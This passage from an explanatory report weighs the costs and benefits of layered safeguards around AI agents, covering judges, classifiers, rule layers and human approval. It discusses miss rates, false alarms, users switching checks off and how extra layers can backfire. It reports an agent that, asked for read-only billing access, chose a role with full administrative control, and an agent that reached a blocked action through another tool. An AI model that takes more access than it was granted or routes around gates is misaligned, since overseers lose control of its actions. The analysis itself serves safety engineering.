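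The formula assumes that false alarms are independent. In practice they probably cluster, since a judge that flags one harmless command is likely to flag similar ones. Clustering would leave more sessions with no false alarms and give the others several in a row. After three in a row, auto mode stops and asks for a person.

The harm from a wrong block varies widely. Anthropic says it usually leads to a single retry, in which the agent reconsiders and finds another way. In OpenAI's example, the agent recovered on its own from four of seven denials. But if the gate wrongly blocks the only command that would restore the booking service, and nobody is awake to overrule it, one false alarm could mean losing a night's bookings.

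Payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions in auto mode included a denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the judge is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks", but the figure doesn't show whether the denials were correct or whether they slowed legitimate tasks. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one wrong denial even if the agent does nothing harmful. Gusto would have to examine the blocked actions to find out how many denials were correct.

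Each added gate has its own false alarms. Two gates that each block 5% of harmless actions will together block 9.75% if their false alarms are independent, but only 5% if they always block the same actions. The independence that makes layers so much better at catching harm therefore also makes them block more harmless actions. A gate that checks for something quite different from the others is usually the most useful one to add, but the owner should expect it to block different harmless actions as well.

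Adding up the false alarms of separate gates can also underestimate the total. The seven chatbot safeguards described earlier were expected to refuse 60 of 100 harmless requests when used together, but they refused 83. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculate that the total would have been 81 if the safeguards had refused requests independently of one another. On a second collection of 400 harmless requests, the safeguards together refused 398. The model alone had refused 8% of the first collection and 16% of the second, so the safeguards caused most of the refusals but not all.

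The extra refusals didn't always bring extra protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair let through fewer harmful requests than its better safeguard did alone. An operator of such a pair would pay for a second safeguard without measurable benefit. Gates that only allow or block an action should interfere with each other less.

### Computing costs

The best-documented computing costs are for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, models that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In 2025 Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot and raised the share of requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points. The rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*.

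The successor is much cheaper. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare it with the older system and two intermediate designs:

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
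| Older system, with separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for what it flags | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier for what it flags | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Costs are calculated the same way as delays. In the third design, the small classifier runs on every request and costs about a third as much per request as the larger one, which runs on about 10% of requests. The total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the larger classifier on every request. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that total, so most of the remaining potential savings were in the first stage.

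The researchers replaced that first stage with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot's own model already produces as it works. The probe therefore adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 calculations for each word or part of a word, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. The probe sends 5.5% of traffic on to the second stage. Of the four designs, this one needed the least computation and was also the hardest to get past in Anthropic's tests.

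Part of the saving came from newer models and better software rather than from the two-stage design. An updated classifier alone cut the cost to about a third of the second design's.

Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% of requests to 0.05%, when measured against the older system in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison. Anthropic's announcement claims an 87% drop because it compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The cheapest design refused slightly more requests than either of the intermediate ones.

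An owner can't expect the same rates from a gate around an operations agent. Few ordinary conversations look like requests for help with a nerve agent, but a harmless deletion and a disastrous one may use the same command. A company that rents its model also usually can't attach a probe to it, because it has no access to the model's internal numbers.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents has a higher overhead, which the company estimated in August 2026 at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models. The figure varied a good deal with the type of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a spokesperson's explanation that the figure reflects internal research, so it may not apply to customers. Like Anthropic's, the system starts with probes that need little computing, but behind them are models that read an agent's reasoning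 and tool use, and others that can read a whole transcript. Reading that much text probably explains most of the difference between 1% and 20%.

Even a 20% increase in the cost of running an agent is a small sum for most companies. If the booking service spends $5,000 a year on running its agent, the monitoring would add about $1,000. Human review soon costs more. At $60 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $10, so if an agent takes 200,000 actions a year and sends 1% of them to a person, the reviews would cost $20,000. At a rate of 0.4%, the $5 false alarms in the earlier example would add $4,000.

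Stricter containment can delay work even more. In the week after OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, the number of graphics processors assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, so part of the capacity went to other work. The fall reflects the disruption from one sudden change, and a company that builds containment in from the start should face much less disruption.

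### Approval and the speed of delivery

Software companies had argued about the cost of approvals long before they used AI agents. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now run by Google, surveys technical staff about how their organisations deliver software. Its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps Report* looked at organisations where someone outside the team, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board, had to approve each significant change. Respondents there were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers, who released software less often and took longer to put changes into use. DORA found no evidence that organisations with more formal approval had fewer failed changes. It recommended review by colleagues within the team, supported by automatic tests.

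These are correlations in survey answers, and the cause could run the other way, since a company with fragile systems and a history of failures has good reason to require more approvals. The survey also concerned routine changes, which companies can usually reverse. The results are a strong reason not to send every change an agent makes to a committee, but they provide little evidence on whether to require approval for one deletion a week.

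Anthropic claims that among customers on its Team and Enterprise plans, auto mode users "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, or proposed changes to a code base). It doesn't say whether "ship" means that the team accepted the change or only that the user submitted it. If the whole difference came from replacing manual approval, manual approval would be reducing those teams' output by a fifth (1 − 1 ÷ 1.25 = 20%), much more than any of the computing costs above.

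Anthropic gives no study design, however, and the figure doesn't show that auto mode was the cause. People who already produced the most code had the most prompts to get rid of, and so the strongest reason to switch. Teams may also have adopted auto mode alongside a better model. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure the value of the work, since the same work can go out as one large change or five small ones.

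In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on some plans and left it optional on others, which put it in a good position to get better evidence. Comparing how output changed in the two groups would remove much of the bias that comes from users choosing whether to switch, and assigning the default at random would remove nearly all of it.

Whether a gate saves time also depends on what people did before. It saves time for someone who used to approve each command by hand, but a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and any gate slows those users down. Trębacz and colleagues say their own system "sacrifices speed for security" compared with giving the agent full access.

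### When one more layer is worth its cost

For losses that have a price, the rule is to add a layer if the yearly loss it prevents exceeds its yearly cost. The loss it prevents is

harmful actions per year × damage from each × fall in the joint miss rate.

Suppose that, without protection, the operations agent would mistakenly delete the live database twice a year, and each deletion would cost $1 million. This is half the damage assumed earlier, and at $2 million all the savings below would double. The miss rates come from Yang's test of 560 written harmful actions, which involved no adversary. The owner starts with one judge, which missed 59 of those actions.

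| Gates | Actions that all the gates missed | Expected loss per year | Saving from the added gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 59 of 560 | $211,000 | – |
| The judge and a second judge | 29 of 560 | $104,000 | $107,000 |
| The judge and a rule layer | 7 of 560 | $25,000 | $186,000 |

The owner should be willing to pay up to $107,000 a year for the second judge or up to $186,000 for the rule layer, including the costs of computing, upkeep, delay and blocked work. A rule layer costs almost nothing to run, but an engineer has to write the rules and revise them as the systems change. If that work costs $20,000 a year, the rule layer is easily worth it. Its advantage over the second judge depends on how well the rules suit the company's systems. If the rule layer missed 53% of harmful actions, as it did on cloud and database commands in the same test, and failed independently of the judge,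 it would save about $99,000 a year, slightly less than the second judge.

Whether a second judge is worth its cost depends mostly on its false alarms. Yang includes two sets of results, collected under different conditions, for a judge that the records list as the same version in both. The judge wrongly blocked 6 of 379 harmless actions in one set and 76 in the other. Suppose the agent proposes 200,000 actions a year, each check costs one cent and each false alarm costs $5. At the lower rate, the judge would cost about $18,000 a year, well below the $107,000 it saves. At the higher rate, it would cost about $202,000, and the owner would be better off without it.

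The owner could also keep the second judge but use it only for deletions. With 500 proposed deletions a year, even the higher false alarm rate would produce only about 100 wrong blocks, costing roughly $500. The owner would still get the full saving, as long as the judge covered every way the agent could delete the database.

The same calculation applies to human approval. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught six of 1,053 commands that the judge had let through. A reviewer who added that little to a judge would save about $11,000 a year, which justifies 50 reviews a year at $10 each but not 2,000.

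A layer's value also depends on the layers already in place. Once the owner has a judge and a rule layer, the expected loss is $25,000 a year, so no further layer can be worth more than that. In Yang's results, adding GPT-5.5 to this pair would cut the joint misses from seven to two and save about $18,000. Adding the other two judges as well would save nothing more, because the rule layer and all four judges together still missed the same two actions. Most owners would stop before adding those two. The $18,000 saving depends on a person responding whenever GPT-5.5 requests a review, since the count treats those requests as catches.

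### Losses without a price

The rule for adding layers uses averages, so it is a poor guide when a single loss would end the company. With a judge and a rule layer, the booking service would lose its database about once in 40 years. Under the rule, the owner should turn down a further layer that costs $30,000 a year, because the expected loss is $25,000 a year. But a company that goes bankrupt in its third year can't recover the money over the next 37. The two layers also fall far short of the owner's earlier limit of one loss in 1,000 years.

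For any loss the company might not survive, the owner should therefore decide on the tolerable frequency first. That frequency determines the minimum protection, and the owner can then look for the cheapest set of layers that provides it. The separate backup will probably be in that set, since a nightly copy costs little and causes no false alarms.

Some losses have no agreed price. If the agent published the bookings, it might reveal where someone hiding from a violent partner was staying. The company could estimate its legal costs, but those don't measure the harm to that person. If the damage from an incident could be anywhere between $1 million and $1 billion, the rule layer is worth between $186,000 and $186 million a year, and the owner could justify almost any decision by choosing a number in that range.

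Much of the damage may also fall on outsiders, as it did on the car rental offices that relied on PocketOS. A company that counts only its own losses will buy too few layers, even with a more precise estimate.

In such cases it can help to calculate how bad a loss would have to be to justify another layer. A layer that costs $30,000 a year and would prevent nearly all of the remaining 0.025 losses a year is worth buying if one loss is worse than losing $1.2 million (30,000 ÷ 0.025). The owner then only has to decide whether a stranger's safety is worth more than that, without putting an exact price on it.

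## Whether added layers can make a system less safe

The calculations so far assume that an extra layer can at worst waste time and money, but a safeguard can also cause an accident. In 1966 a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, blocked the flow of coolant and partly melted the core. Engineers had installed the zirconium as an additional safety feature, according to Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*.

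### The argument from complexity

The general argument that extra safeguards can backfire has three premises:

1. Every layer adds parts, settings and interactions with the rest of the system.
2. Some of these create new faults, and some hide faults that were already there.
3. Each further layer prevents less harm than the one before, but brings about as many new faults.

If all three are true, risk falls with the first few layers and rises again after some point.

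After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known version of the argument that added layers can make a system less safe. His *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* argues that some systems have accidents nobody can foresee or prevent. In these systems, parts affect each other in unplanned ways (interactive complexity), and trouble spreads before operators understand it (tight coupling). Safety systems and backups help, he writes, "but the complexity of systems outruns all controls". The publisher's summary of his later book, *Normal Accidents*, cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown.

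The first premise is easy to accept, because four layers form six pairs that might interact and eight layers form 28. The layers also need something to coordinate them. Downer (2009) points out in *When Failure is an Option* that backup equipment needs a further system to detect a failure and switch over, and that this system has to be at least as reliable as the equipment it manages. Duplicating the switching system doesn't solve the problem, because the duplicates would also need a system to manage them. In the booking service, the equivalent is the software that decides what happens when a gate doesn't respond in time. If somebody sets it to let actions through, a single slowdown could disable every gate at once.

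A second backup makes permanent loss of the bookings less likely, but it is also another copy of customers' details that could leak. Improving a layer can open gaps too. After Apollo Research tested auto mode with artificial attacks, Anthropic strengthened the judge. On a separate set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The change was good overall, since the total miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but the new misses show why an owner should repeat the old tests after every improvement.

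Layers hide faults because equipment that rarely has to work can break without anyone noticing. A presentation published by USENIX summarises Perrow's example from Three Mile Island, where two valves in an emergency system were in the wrong position and normal operation had given no sign of it. Downer raises a similar worry about the Boeing 737's rudder control, whose second slide did little work and could fail unnoticed. If a rule layer stops nearly every dangerous command, the owner might not notice for months that the judge behind it has stopped working.

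Each layer also produces alerts that divide people's attention. According to Perrow, American utilities sent their regulator about 2,000 reports a year about events that might affect safety, and the regulator had no reasonable system for analysing them.

### Where the risk turns upward

Aircraft engines illustrate the third premise. Downer gives the example of an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With one engine, the chance of disaster is 10%. A second engine reduces it to 2.8%, but having four raises it to 3.9% because there are more engines that could explode. These probabilities are deliberately absurd, but Boeing used the same reasoning with realistic probabilities to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines.

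The same calculation is possible for the booking database. Suppose again that the agent would mistakenly delete it twice a year without protection, and that each of *N* independent layers misses 10%. Suppose also that each layer has some yearly chance *c* of destroying the data itself, perhaps through a faulty restoration that overwrites live bookings. Then roughly

losses per year = 2 × 0.1ᴺ + N × c.

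| Layers | No layer ever causes a loss | Each causes one in 10,000 years | Each causes one in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One loss in 50 years | One in 50 years | One in 45 years |
| 3 | One in 500 | One in 435 | One in 200 |
| 4 | One in 5,000 | One in 1,670 | One in 238 |
| 5 | One in 50,000 | One in 1,920 | One in 199 |
| 6 | One in 500,000 | One in 1,660 | One in 167 |

In the middle column, four layers meet the owner's limit of one loss in 1,000 years. A fifth layer helps slightly, and a sixth does harm. In the last column, no number of layers meets the limit, and the owner would do better to make the existing layers safer.

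The argument from complexity is sound, but the turning point depends on *c*, which nobody appears to have measured for safeguards around agents. Many gates can only refuse an action, so they are unlikely to delete anything themselves, but they can still do damage by blocking an urgent repair.

### Sagan's three mechanisms

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American nuclear sites rushed to add guards. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could make the sites less secure. Long extracts from the paper, reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, describe three ways added protection can backfire.

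An added layer can make a system less safe by becoming a common cause of failure itself. Every new guard is another person who might be working for the attackers. Similarly, a program that judges every command also reads any password in it, and whoever controls the program's settings can let any command through.

Added layers can also make a system less safe because people, unlike mechanical parts, know that they have backups and rely on them. Sagan calls this social shirking. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that it is partly why more than 100 reviewers failed to notice that switches on NASA's Genesis spacecraft were upside down.

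The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a reviewer reads every deletion the agent proposes and misses 20% of the mistaken ones. The owner adds a filter that misses 60%. If the reviewer stayed as careful as before and the misses were independent, the joint miss rate would fall to 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. But the reviewer assumes that the filter has dealt with the dangerous requests, and now misses 50% of those that remain. The joint miss rate is

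0.6 × 0.5 = 30%.

Of every 100 mistaken deletions, 30 now go ahead, compared with 20 before the owner added the filter.

In general, a filter makes things worse if

reviewer's miss rate behind the filter > reviewer's miss rate alone ÷ filter's miss rate.

Here the threshold is 20% ÷ 60%, or about 33%. A filter that misses less than 20% could not do harm in this way even if the reviewer approved everything, so the danger comes from putting a weak filter in front of a good reviewer. Yang's rule layer missed half the dangerous database commands in areas its rules did not target, so it would be a weak filter there.

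A rise in the reviewer's miss rate does not prove shirking. If the filter missed all 20 deletions that the reviewer would have missed anyway, the reviewer would miss 20 of the remaining 60, or 33%, while being as careful as before. Only a rate above the threshold shows that the filter has made the reviewer less careful. The owner can check for this by planting the same test cases with the filter on and off.

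Nobody knows how strong this effect usually is. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that Sagan assumed its strength, since no public data existed. In Sagan's model, one guard is 75% effective, and each guard added takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn compared this with models in which each addition multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. These are the resulting chances that at least one guard succeeds:

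| Guards | Sagan's model | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds the multiplying models more plausible, because many sites use large guard forces and their managers evidently don't expect six guards to be useless. He also thinks a larger force could make each guard more effective, since guards who expect to lose may run away. He proposes collecting data from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. In all three models a second guard helps, so shirking is a better reason to test a second approver than to refuse one.

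Sagan's remaining mechanism is that people take greater risks when they feel protected. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had two rubber O-rings in each critical booster joint. The night before the January 1986 launch, four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold weakened both rings. Other accounts of the decision emphasise pressure to launch or NASA's engineering culture, so the example is at best weak evidence for this mechanism.

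If an owner adds a gate that cuts the miss rate tenfold, then lets the agent manage ten times as many databases, the company will lose databases as often as before. This may be a reasonable choice, because the company gets ten times the work at the same total risk. Anthropic advertises a similar benefit, saying auto mode makes it more practical to leave a model running for hours. The danger is that the owner will expand the agent's work by relying on protection that nobody has measured.

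In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated all three mechanisms. With insider threats, security got worse as the guard force grew. Shirking alone only wasted guards, and risk-taking alone did not reduce security, but both made the site more vulnerable to insiders.

Ghaffarzadegan assumed that shirking would make each guard only 70% as effective in a force 20% larger than necessary, which reduces the force's total strength by 16%. Total strength recovers only when the force is nearly twice as large as necessary, and the simulated administrators keep hiring until it does. An owner who adds one approver and stops could be left with weaker protection than before. In the simulation, security did not backfire when the site's ability to supervise its guards grew along with their number. For software, that means budgeting for tests and upkeep with each added layer.

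Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that Sagan overemphasised these dangers. That seems fair when the layers are machines, because only people who know about the added protection can shirk or take risks in response to it.

### When people switch controls off

Norman adds a fourth mechanism, which he calls the dedicated worker problem. If security measures keep people from doing their jobs, the most dedicated workers bypass them, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket.

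Anthropic's figures for June 2026 suggest something similar happens with coding agents. Of active command-line users, 49.5% had written a rule allowing shell commands, including 5% who allowed every command and another 43% whose rules were nearly as broad. The share with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. At some point, 62% of users had switched off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

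If harmful actions are equally common whether the gate is on or off, its real miss rate is

share of sessions with the gate off + share with it on × its measured miss rate.

A gate that misses 10% of what it should catch when on, and is off in a quarter of sessions, misses 32.5% overall (25% + 75% × 10%). Even a perfect gate would miss 25% if it were off that often. A gate that misses 17% but is always left on would be much safer than either, so an owner who adds a strict layer should find out how many people switch everything off because of it.

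The assumption may be too pessimistic, since some people probably bypass the checks only on disposable machines, where it does little harm. The figures also don't prove that people bypass the checks out of annoyance. But the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode, which replaces frequent human approval with a model judge, because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely. The change may have made Gusto safer, even if its human reviewers would have been careful, by reducing the number of sessions that ran with no checks.

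### Layers that only remove access

Dulac and colleagues accept much of Perrow's case against redundancy but reject his conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They argue that he considered only one way to improve safety, adding equipment. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts, and these methods often reduce complexity. Air traffic control is safe partly because it divides the sky into sectors with few links between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes.

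Least privilege works in a similar way. A credential that can't delete databases sends no alerts, causes no delays and gives no verdict that might make a reviewer careless, so it adds almost nothing to *c* in the earlier formula. The complexity argument applies much more strongly to judges, screens and approvals, which process information and pass results to other parts of the system.

Removing an agent's access has side effects. Somebody still has to delete old databases, so another person or program needs that access, and the owner has to protect that as well. If the limits are too tight, a busy engineer may give the agent an administrator's credential to finish a job. The agent can also get the limits wrong when it sets them itself. At Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account,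 a mismatch that auto mode's judge caught.

### Few fixed boundaries or many varied layers

Engineers who take complexity seriously tend to prefer a few fixed boundaries that the agent cannot change. Microsoft follows this approach in Azure SRE Agent and recommends fixed enforcement over a model's judgement. A fixed boundary works the same way whether the agent is confused, mistaken or under an attacker's control. If there are only a few, one engineer can understand them all and test each thoroughly.

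The case against adding layers is even stronger when the adversary is capable. OscarD (2025) argues in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that such an attacker may get through any number of weak layers with very little extra effort, so the money is better spent on one highly secure layer. More layers also make it harder to think about the defences as a whole, which makes a mistake in the safety case more likely.

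The opposing view is that every boundary has gaps its designers don't know about. Microsoft's own experience supports this, since after a year in production it was still finding gaps such as the blocked action that the agent could perform through another tool. A safety engineer who commented on OscarD's post objected that the point of having several barriers is that even a great one may fail, and that this doesn't excuse making any of them weak. OscarD replied that limited budgets force a choice between a few strong layers and a larger number of weaker ones.

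Suppose a boundary works perfectly if its designers specified it correctly, but there is a 2% chance that they left a gap on the route a harmful action will take. Its average miss rate is then 2%. Adding a judge that independently misses 10% of harmful actions would reduce this to 0.2%, because the judge may notice a harmful action on a route the designers never considered.

Much of the disagreement is about how completely anyone can specify a boundary. The rule "This agent may not delete this database" is nearly complete if the database enforces it, because it covers one action on one target. The rule "This agent may not reveal customers' private details" is much harder to specify, because the agent could reveal them in a summary, a file name or an answer to a support ticket. A fixed boundary can stop the agent from contacting unknown websites, but it can't detect every private detail in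 a message to a permitted recipient.

The two sides also disagree about whether varied layers miss different things. If three layers each miss 20% and fail independently, their joint miss rate is 0.8%, better than the single boundary's 2%. If they share half of their misses, the joint rate is at least 10%, and the boundary is far better. The measured results for gates favour variety only where the layers work differently, as a rule layer and a judge do.

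For the booking service, this suggests a fixed boundary around deletion, with a separate backup in case the boundary has a gap. No fixed rule covers leaks well, so they need more varied layers: limits on where the agent can send data, a filter for known secrets, and a judge that reads outgoing messages.

### When to remove a layer

One sign that a layer should be removed is that it catches no harmful actions that all the other layers miss. Blocks that another layer would also have made don't count, so a layer can block hundreds of commands a month without adding anything. In Anthropic's test, human approval came close to adding nothing, with six catches of its own in 1,053. A lack of such catches in normal operation isn't enough reason to remove a layer, because a good backup may go unused for years. Planted cases are a fairer test. If the other layers miss 100 varied planted cases and this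 layer catches none of them, it probably catches fewer than 3% of such cases.

Frequent overrides are another sign, although some are normal. In the earlier example of a gate that blocked 67 actions in a month, engineers would have been right to release the 49 harmless ones. But if they released 65, they must have released at least 16 of the 18 harmful ones. The gate would then stop at most two of the month's 20 harmful actions, and engineers would learn to dismiss its warnings. The owner should first try to reduce the false alarms, and remove the gate if that fails.

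A layer with no owner is perhaps the most dangerous kind, because people still rely on it. Nobody revises its rules when the systems change, tests it after an update or notices when it stops working. If nobody will own it, the owner of the booking service should stop counting it toward the required depth and plan its removal.

Removing a gate changes a live system, so it needs some care. The owner can first let the gate record its decisions without blocking anything, while another layer covers the same harm. If the gate catches nothing that the other layers miss, the owner can delete its code, settings and credentials. Leaving the unused parts in place is risky, as Knight Capital's old trading function showed.
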